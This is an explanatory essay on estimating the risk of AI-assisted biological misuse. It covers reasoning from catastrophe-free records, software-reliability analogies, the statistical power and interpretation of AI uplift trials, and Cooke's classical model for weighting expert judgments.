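These three people have seen the same record and made no mistakes, yet their upper bounds differ by a factor of about twenty. Only the one who started with no opinion has changed their view much. If a developer says that ten years without a catastrophe support its 0.5 percent figure, nearly all of the support must have come from its threat model.

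Even a prior meant to express no opinion affects the result. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives an average of 5 percent after ten quiet years instead of 10. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes methods that claim to add no information for this reason, and recommends that analysts openly state their actual prior knowledge and report the whole range of resulting beliefs.

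The paper also warns that cautious upper bounds can mislead when used in later calculations, such as estimates of AI uplift. Suppose an analyst sets the yearly chance of an attack without AI at 26 percent, because ten quiet years do not exclude it. The 0.25 percentage points that the safeguarded model adds in the invented example would then look trivial. An upper bound that is cautious for estimating residual harm is therefore not cautious for estimating uplift, because a high baseline makes the AI system look harmless. Multiplying several upper bounds has the opposite effect and overstates the risk. As *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism compounds, and the product is more extreme than a 95 percent bound on the whole.

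### What engineers learned from failure-free software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants have faced this problem for decades, because they need failure rates so low that no practical test would produce a failure. They have an advantage over people studying AI misuse because they can run the same program repeatedly under controlled conditions.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long such tests would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average. Engineers testing one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

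Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait by measuring how fast a program improves as they fix its bugs and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six experimental programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined systems in which three separately written programs vote, so that the system fails only when at least two programs fail together. If the programs fail independently, this almost never happens. But if joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours, engineers could test for a hundred years, probably see none, assume independence and calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low. They concluded that experiments can disprove a model of joint failures but cannot confirm that it is accurate at such low rates. A threat model that multiplies the probabilities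 of an attack's steps has the same weakness, because a link between steps can account for most of the risk and still be too rare to appear in any test.

Their calculations allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month in real use, but a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the waiting time shrinks to about 16 days. A developer can test a safeguard on millions of requests this way. Testing can't speed up the decisions of real attackers, though, so it doesn't help estimate the number of attempts.

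Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' theorem. For someone who starts with no opinion, a period without failure gives only even odds of another period as long. In one of their examples, an observer who had seen a program run for a thousand hours without failure could believe it would typically run for a million only by starting with a 46 percent belief that it would last that long, so almost none of the final confidence came from the test.

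Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that the basic argument still held. They denied having proposed a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on how much relevant evidence someone can collect about a particular system. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation and the program that marks the answers were correct.

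### Conservative Bayesian inference

A later method, conservative Bayesian inference, is meant to make the prior easier to defend. Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, but one might be able to justify a single statement, such as being 80 percent sure that the rate is below some value. An assessor using the method considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

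Zhao and colleagues proved that when the aim is to show that a rate is below some limit, the least favourable prior puts all its probability on two values. If there have been no failures, these are the highest rate that the assessor's statement allows and a rate just above the limit. Suppose a regulator is 80 percent sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is no more than 0.5 percent, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it is no more than 2 percent. The least favourable prior puts 80 percent on 0.5 percent and 20 percent just above 2 percent, so the likelihood ratio for ten years without a catastrophe is again 1.16. Those ten years raise her confidence that the chance is no more than 2 percent from 80 to 82 percent, and she needs about a hundred such years to reach 95 percent.

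This caution greatly increases the amount of testing needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many tests a program must pass to justify a 99 percent chance that it will handle the next 46 tasks. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible, it must pass 4,602. With the least favourable priors that share a few properties with that one, it must pass between 39,000 and 47,000. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so an assessor cannot use one cautious prior for every claim.

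Good earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. A widely cited RAND study used the classical method and found that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reduced this to 69 million by starting from a strong belief that the car was safe. But in another example, with 43 deaths, the paper's conservative method required ten to twenty times more miles than the alternatives.

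All of these results assume that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that, when the earlier evidence is weak, more successful runs can eventually lower the confidence that an assessor can justify. This is because a long run of successes is also what one would expect if each test nearly repeated the last. Years without a catastrophe may also nearly repeat one another. If the same few people are capable of an attack every year, and none of them has wanted to try, ten years may provide little more information than one.

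### Why pooling adds so little

The simplest way to get a longer record would be to combine years, countries or AI models. Combining years works only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe has stayed about the same, and for AI misuse it almost certainly hasn't. The extra safeguards against biological misuse date only from 2025, so the record under roughly present conditions is little more than a year long. One year without a catastrophe rules out only yearly chances above 95 percent. Earlier years are evidence about baseline harm, since attackers then had weaker AI systems or none.

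Even if the danger grew smoothly, the early years would provide little evidence about the present rate of catastrophes. Suppose the yearly rate has doubled every year for ten years. The first nine years together then carried about as much risk as the tenth, so ten years without a catastrophe are equivalent to about two such years at the present rate. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the present rate would be about 1.5 catastrophes a year.

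Counting countries separately does not lower the upper bound on the world's yearly risk. Two hundred countries over ten years make 2,000 country-years without a catastrophe, so the upper bound is 0.15 percent per country per year. Multiplied by 200 countries, that is 30 percent per year for the world, the same bound as before. Dividing the record by models, users or conversations has the same result. A billion conversations without a catastrophe give a tiny bound for each conversation, but that bound has to be multiplied by another billion conversations next year.

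A developer might argue instead that its next model probably won't cause a catastrophe because its earlier ones didn't. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for software companies with a good history. If someone starts with no opinion about a method's success rate and sees it succeed in all $n$ attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten safe models, the chance that the next is unsafe is therefore 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

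*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a more careful way to reuse an old record. In its example, a self-driving car that has operated in winter now has to operate in summer, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 new summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. A developer releasing a more capable model could seldom start out 90 percent sure that it is no more dangerous than the last.

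Aviation has a partial way around the problem. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that a new airliner might make a thousand test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights in service. Regulators cannot predict a whole fleet's lifetime safety from the test flights, but at first they need enough confidence only for a small fleet's first six months. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, the record supports the next six months of a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose planning a rollout this way, so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage while the record grows.

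An AI developer could also release a model to a small group first, which would limit the harm if its estimate were wrong. But quiet months would be weaker evidence for a model than for an airliner, because the developer may replace the model before the record is long enough to use and because attacks take time. In the invented example, all of the residual harm comes from attackers who persist for six months, so three quiet months after a release would be almost no evidence about them.

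### Two ways to misread a quiet record

A decade without a catastrophe does not show that the danger was exaggerated. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2 percent, 82 percent of decades would pass without one, and even at 10 percent about a third would. A quiet record with safeguards in place also does not show that removing them would be safe.

A record without catastrophes is still evidence against high estimates of risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 30 percent, the probability of ten years without one would be less than 3 percent. If the yearly chance were 0.5 percent, that probability would be about 95 percent, or 34 times as high. Ten quiet years would therefore be strong evidence against a model that predicted a catastrophe every three years, as long as conditions had not changed much.

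Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported that some engineers in their field wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether, while others cited the 1993 paper to defend certifying software without any numerical evidence. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation is useful if it shows how little reason there is for confidence.

A record without catastrophes is probably most useful for catching an estimate that is wildly wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue that a risk figure should include the chance that the assessment behind it is mistaken, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX. Strigini (2025) gave an example in a workshop talk. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have an accident rate of one in ten million flights, and the other 10 percent have a rate of one in a hundred. A passenger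 on a new type then accepts a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the small chance that the assessment was bad.

The same reasoning applies to the developer's 0.5 percent. Suppose a regulator is 90 percent sure that the yearly chance is no higher than this, and has no idea how high it might be otherwise. The least favourable prior gives these figures:

| Quiet years so far | Highest justified chance of a catastrophe next year |
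|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 0.6% |

Ten years without a catastrophe reduce the figure more than tenfold, although they barely help distinguish a rate of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent. The reduction comes from ruling out the very high rates that a badly mistaken assessment might have missed. The figure never falls below 0.5 percent, however long the record gets, because the regulator has no evidence for a lower rate. If the developer then releases a new model, and the regulator cannot say that it is no more dangerous than the old one, she has to go back to the figure in the first row.

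## How far can uplift experiments confirm the estimate?

Settling an estimate from the record of attacks would take two centuries, but an uplift trial can produce more than a hundred results in a few weeks. Those results bear on one factor in a risk model, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and they come from volunteers doing harmless work.

### The design of a trial

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers in the threat model, usually novices, and assign them to groups at random, so that any difference in talent between the groups is due to chance. One group uses the AI system. The comparison group usually has ordinary internet access, because the aim is to measure what AI adds to the tools attackers already have. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so both groups work on a proxy task, which is safe but requires similar skills. The researchers also choose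 an endpoint in advance, which is the result they will count as success.

The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten participants used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. This design measures how much Beam adds to the help that Kimi K3 can already give. The same model could show no uplift in this comparison but a large uplift over the internet alone.

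An internet-only group is also hard to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers, that participants can use commercial AI tools at home, and that people who know each other may share what they learn. All of these would make the measured uplift too small.

A trial doesn't show how many people want to attack, whether an AI system would encourage more of them to try, or how many people an attack would kill. It also covers only part of the chance of success, since a real attacker must get hold of materials and avoid detection. These limits may explain why forecasters in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* only roughly doubled their estimates of outbreak risk when told to imagine a trial with a fivefold uplift.

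### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions, on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials.

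The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Anyone who dropped out counted as a failure.

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

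Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and the gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it became significant when the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

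Because few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

A risk model could overstate uplift if it multiplied the estimate for a typical task across the steps of an attack. An analyst who applied a 1.42-fold increase to each of five steps would get nearly a sixfold increase in the chance of completing the attack. But the estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, which suggests that the gains did not compound, at least over three tasks.

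### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if the effect is real. When researchers compare two success rates, the number of people they need in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is the true success rate without AI and $p_1$ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power. With 76 people in each group and a $p_0$ of 6.6 percent, solving for $p_1$ gives about 22 percent. AI would have had to more than triple the success rate for the researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, but this lowers the figure only to about 20 percent.

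| True success rate with AI | Increase over 6.6% | Power with 76 people per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 1.42 times | 9% | 1,500 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | 28% | 320 |
| 19.8% | 3 times | 69% | 100 |
| 22% | 3.3 times | 79% | 77 |
| 33% | 5 times | 99% | 32 |

If AI did multiply success by 1.42, a trial of this size would miss it about nine times out of ten. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, which would have given them 90 percent power, but the tasks proved much harder than their pilot tests suggested. They later calculated that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The formula above gives 34 and 67 percent for a one-sided test.

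The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out uplift. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates on the primary endpoint runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Likelihood ratios are more informative. When the baseline success rate is chosen to fit the data best under each hypothesis, the observed results are about 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate, which is weak evidence against doubling. They are nearly 40 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it multiplies the success rate by five, which is strong evidence against an uplift of that size.

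The absolute difference can be estimated more precisely than the ratio. Its standard 95 percent interval runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. Righetti, who is also an author of the trial, used two tests in his bioterrorism model. One was whether AI would enable an extra 10 percent of science graduates to complete a demanding virology task. The mid-2025 models appear to have fallen short of that, although most of the trial's participants had not graduated and the tasks were not the ones he had in mind.

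The invented bioterrorism example illustrates what the trial could contribute to an estimate. The example's baseline harm was 250 deaths a year. If the ratio for a typical task applied to the whole attack, an unprotected model would raise this to 355, with a range from 185 to 655. The example assumes that the model makes an attack eight times as likely to succeed, causing 2,000 deaths a year, and that assumption would then look far too high. But if the model also led one more person a year to attempt an attack, that would add another 71 deaths, which the trial could not detect.

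### Tests on paper and on screen

Trials done on a computer usually find more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems from eight question sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, or about 3.4 times as high. The abstract's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the AI group scored 27.7 percent, the internet group 5.1 percent and experts without AI 22.2 percent.

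The study had few participants for its number of questions. Ten paid participants without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with programming skills did the long coding problems, usually one each. The ten in particular may not represent novices in general.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) collected nine earlier studies of harmful tasks. Four published no uplift figure. The other five reported the ratio of the average score with AI to the average score without it, or enough data to calculate it.

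| Study | Task | Ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 (15 teams) | Planning a biological attack | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 (100 people) | Research for a biological threat | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025: Claude Opus 4 | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | 2.5 | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstructing a virus | 1.97 | Not stated |

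The RAND study, an early test of whether chatbots help people plan an attack, found no significant difference in the plans' viability and is still often cited. But it had only four to six teams in each condition, and with five teams per group, researchers can reliably detect only a very large difference of about two standard deviations or more. OpenAI's study had 25 people per group and could reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is still large. Neither result rules out a moderate uplift, even from the models of the time.

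The developers' ratios also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times and got a ratio of 2.1 in one trial, 1.5 in another and 1.32 in the virus exercise. The first result was significant and the second was not. Vaccaro and colleagues don't say whether the third was. A risk modeller could enter either 2.1 or 1.32 and still be using the developer's own results.

A ratio of scores may not equal the ratio of the chances of success. If a plan fails whenever it omits a critical step, one that scores 60 percent could be just as useless as one that scores 30 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio of scores partly because researchers can compare it across tasks and scales. But it seems wrong for a risk model, which needs the chance that an attack works.

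The computer-based and laboratory results disagree, although less sharply than a comparison of 4.16 with 1.42 would suggest. If baseline accuracy is 5 percent, the range in Zhang and colleagues' study corresponds to roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times the baseline, which barely overlaps with the laboratory range of 0.74 to 2.62. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

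The results hint that AI may mainly save novices the work of finding information, which would help them much more on a written test than on a task that depends on skilled hands. In the one test set where the AI group did not beat the internet group, Zhang and colleagues had given the participants the key scientific paper. In the laboratory, AI users asked for their first materials sooner in the DNA-assembly task but did not get the right ones any faster, because the models often gave wrong answers. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

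### From volunteers to attackers

None of the volunteers was trying to hurt anyone, and several features of the trials could make their results misleading about people who are. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the laboratory trial's authors wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

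The laboratory trial tested harmless proxy tasks separately, with the materials supplied and some of the tasks simplified. A real attacker would also have to set up the laboratory, obtain everything and join the steps together. The trial did not measure whether an AI system would help more or less with those parts than with the tested ones.

**Limited time.** Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. In the invented example, all the residual harm came from attackers who persisted for six months. A trial of this length would therefore be most informative about the attackers who contribute least to the harm. A longer trial might show more uplift, because the AI group was ahead on most intermediate steps when time ran out, or less, because the internet group might have caught up.

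A determined attacker might learn over months to use AI better than the participants in these experiments did, and other people might build tools that make it easier. In the laboratory trial, participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, even though the models might have been able to diagnose problems from images. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the best answers available. However, participants in the laboratory trial who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

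Hong and colleagues ran their study with the classifiers off, so they measured the uplift from something close to an unprotected model. To get residual uplift from their result, an analyst would still have to account for the time that attackers lose to the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards in place, so an analyst who reduced their uplift figure to allow for the same safeguards would be counting them twice. In that study, 89.6 percent of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This is weak evidence about how the safeguards would perform in an attack, since most of these novices were answering test questions and not asking for help with a weapon.

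Most trials study novices because there are so many of them, but people with some training may gain more, since they can ask better questions and notice mistakes. An estimate based on novice trials could therefore be accurate for novices and still miss most of the risk. A METR researcher expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to find and success is harder to define when the task is to design something new.

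*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that researchers should record in detail how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical tests, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve a threat model, and much of what Hong and colleagues learned about wrong answers and unused features came from this kind of description. But comparing an estimate with a limit requires a number and a range, which description alone does not provide.

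### How quickly the results age

A trial measures uplift only from the models its participants used. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, and the researchers added two of them partway through. The paper appeared six months after the last session. Anthropic's results on the virus exercise suggest how fast measured uplift can change. The ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, although Reflection reports that it has begun laboratory work on more capable models.

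The comparison group's result should stay useful longer than the rest of the trial. Experts had disagreed widely about how often novices could do this work at all, and the group's 6.6 percent success rate gives later researchers a baseline. METR's author proposes running trials about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmark tests that developers use on each new model. He put the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he estimated for one leading biology benchmark. The main constraint was staff, since a team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year.

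He said this proposal works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards on a released model after a bad result, and if the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, cannot take them back, so trial results that arrive six months later are too late.

Repeating the trial at the same size might not reveal a change either. After seeing the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. If the 2030 forecast were right and the comparison group stayed at 6.6 percent, a trial with 76 people per group would have about a 16 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Researchers would need about 650 people per group for an 80 percent chance.

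### A proposed standard

Vaccaro and colleagues' framework is an attempt to make uplift trials comparable and large enough to be useful. It asks researchers to test people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Without the AI-only condition, nobody can tell whether people are contributing anything or just passing on the model's answers. The main result is the uplift ratio,

$$U=\frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

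A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, and the framework treats this as a warning that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, an infinite ratio could easily occur by chance. If 1 percent of novices can do a task unaided, a group of 76 has about a 47 percent chance of including no one who can. A single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

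The framework treats missing a dangerous model as worse than raising a false alarm, which reverses the usual priorities of behavioural science. Researchers would choose the smallest uplift that matters for safety (fivefold in its example) and recruit enough people for a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The laboratory trial meets this standard, which would require only about 53 people per group at a baseline of 6.6 percent. But a fivefold threshold may be far too lenient. In the invented example, the safeguarded model doubled the chance of success, which was enough to add 250 deaths a year.

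Under the framework, researchers follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test. They state beforehand the largest uplift they would consider harmless, and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task would support a claim that uplift is below threefold, but not below twofold. A regulator could ask developers to state such a limit before a trial begins, so that they could not choose it to fit the result.

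The proposals for proxy tasks are less developed. Researchers would describe every task by features such as complexity, expertise and materials, calculate how similar two tasks are, and check whether uplift on one predicts uplift on others like it. This would show whether one safe task predicts another, but the dangerous task would remain untested because nobody can ethically run it. The framework is also inconsistent about how good the prediction must be. The threshold suggested in the main text is that a proxy should explain at least 25 percent of the variation in results on other tasks, while the threshold in the appendix is a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6 percent.

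To keep uplift estimates from going out of date, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a formula that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is too high. There is not yet enough data to fit such a formula, because only a handful of uplift ratios have been published, and they cover different tasks and come mostly from one developer. The laboratory trial is also a reason for caution, because its researchers chose the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks and still found little uplift.

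## How does Cooke's classical model test experts, and does it work?

Attack records and uplift trials don't measure some factors in a risk model, such as how many people would attempt an attack in a given year. Analysts get these numbers from experts, who often disagree. They can use Cooke's classical model to decide how much each expert's answer should count. The analysts add seed questions, whose answers they know but the experts don't. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions, which nobody can answer yet.

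Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the method in the late 1980s. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) trace it to publications from 1987 to 1991 and list treating experts as statistical hypotheses among its distinguishing features. If an expert gives something a 5 percent chance on each of many questions, the results can contradict those probabilities, just as repeated tosses can contradict the claim that a coin is fair.

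Nuclear safety was an early use of the classical model. Programs that calculate the consequences of a reactor accident rely on uncertain inputs, such as how a radioactive plume would spread. In the 1990s the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a joint project on these uncertainties. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) lists the project's reports, which cover the spread of radioactive material, its passage through the food chain, radiation doses and effects on health. Volcanologists and public health agencies have since used the method.

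### Scoring an expert's uncertainty

Experts usually give three numbers for each question, their 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles. There should be a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50 percent chance that it is below the middle one and a 95 percent chance that it is below the highest.

Suppose a police force asks two criminologists for low, middle and high estimates of how many burglaries a town had last year, a figure it has not published. The careful expert answers 160, 220 and 280, and the overconfident expert answers 210, 220 and 230. The true number, 247, falls between the careful expert's middle and high estimates but above all three of the overconfident expert's.

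The three numbers create four bins, which should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. Over 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in them. The calibration score measures how badly the actual counts depart from this. The analyst first calculates

$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of seeds, $p_k$ is the probability the expert gave to bin $k$ and $s_k$ is the share of true values that fell in it. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. $T$ is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is then

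$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ge T\right)$$

which is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as $T$. If the expert's probabilities were right and the seeds were independent, a mismatch this large would occur about that often by chance.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | $T$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
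| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful expert | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Overconfident expert | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16.4 | 0.001 |

The overconfident expert's ranges missed nine of the 20 true values, when they should have missed about two. A well-calibrated expert would perform this badly only about once in a thousand tests.

The careful expert's score of 0.97 means that her counts would be unsurprising if she were well calibrated, not that there is a 97 percent chance she is. The score also depends on the number of seeds. If the overconfident expert had the same proportions on only ten seeds, his score would rise to 0.04, because ten questions provide less evidence against him. Cooke therefore recommends scaling the scores to the smaller number of seeds when comparing two studies.

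### Information, weights and pooling

An expert could be well calibrated and still not very useful. For example, anyone can learn the average number of burglaries in similar towns and give the same wide range for all of them. The classical model therefore also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when the expert's three numbers are closer together.

To calculate it, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains the whole panel's answers and the true value, and extends it by 10 percent at each end. If the answers run from 125 to 375, the extended range is 100 to 400. The information score for one question is

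$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the fraction of the extended range that bin $k$ covers, and the expert's overall score is the average over the seeds. The careful expert's bins cover 20, 20, 20 and 40 percent of the range, which gives a score of 0.56. The overconfident expert's score is 2.12. His range is six times narrower than hers, but his information score is less than four times as high.

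An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w_e=\begin{cases}C_e\times I_e & \text{if } C_e\ge\alpha\\ 0 & \text{if } C_e<\alpha\end{cases}$$

If the burglary question is typical of all 20 seeds, the careful expert's product is 0.54 and the overconfident expert's is 0.002, so the overconfident expert would get only 0.4 percent of the weight even without a cut-off. Calibration usually has the largest effect on the weights, because calibration scores can vary a thousandfold within a panel.

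The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_e w_e f_e(x)}{\sum_e w_e}$$

Within each bin, $f_e$ spreads the expert's probability evenly. Suppose both experts give the same three numbers for next year's burglaries. The careful expert's distribution gives a 27.5 percent chance of more than 250 burglaries, and the overconfident expert's gives 4.4 percent. The pooled chance is 16 percent with equal weights and 27 percent with performance weights.

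The analyst tries each possible cut-off, scores the resulting pooled distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke argues that the method does not reject the others, because a smaller group already captures what they know. A common variant calculates the information score separately for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question counts for less on that question.

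Some analysts average the experts' quantiles instead of their distributions. In the example this gives 185, 220 and 255, a range little more than half as wide as the careful expert's. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) cites evidence that this produces overconfident results. In 18 of 33 studies, the averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05.

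### Do performance weights beat a simple average?

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those 33 studies were well calibrated. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Weighting experts by performance makes sense if these gaps reflect lasting differences in skill, but it could do harm if they are mostly luck.

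Cooke and Goossens (2008) reviewed the 45 professional studies done with the method by 2006, which used between 5 and 55 seeds, in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*. They found that performance weights gave better pooled distributions than equal weights. Colson and Cooke found the same in 32 of the 33 studies done between 2006 and 2015. These comparisons are biased towards performance weights, though, because they used the same seeds to set the weights and to judge the result.

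For a fairer test, researchers set the weights using some of the seeds and judge the result on the others. The simplest version leaves out one seed at a time. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tried this on 14 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of them. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in at least nine of 14 studies about 21 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

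Cooke argues that leaving out one seed question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, the two get equal weight, and the pooled chance of heads is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails drops to 32 percent. The test then scores the pool on the missing tail. Removing any other toss shifts the weights against that toss in the same way, so the method looks worse than it is. Cooke seems right about the bias, but his example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that a single observation can change the weights a great deal.

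Larger tests split the seed questions in many ways. Colson and Cooke describe the most extensive one, by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), which tried every possible split in 62 studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of them. The middle of the performance-weighted distribution was closer to the truth than that of the equal-weighted one in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. Most of those predictions reuse the same experts and questions in different combinations, so the 62 studies are a better measure of sample size.

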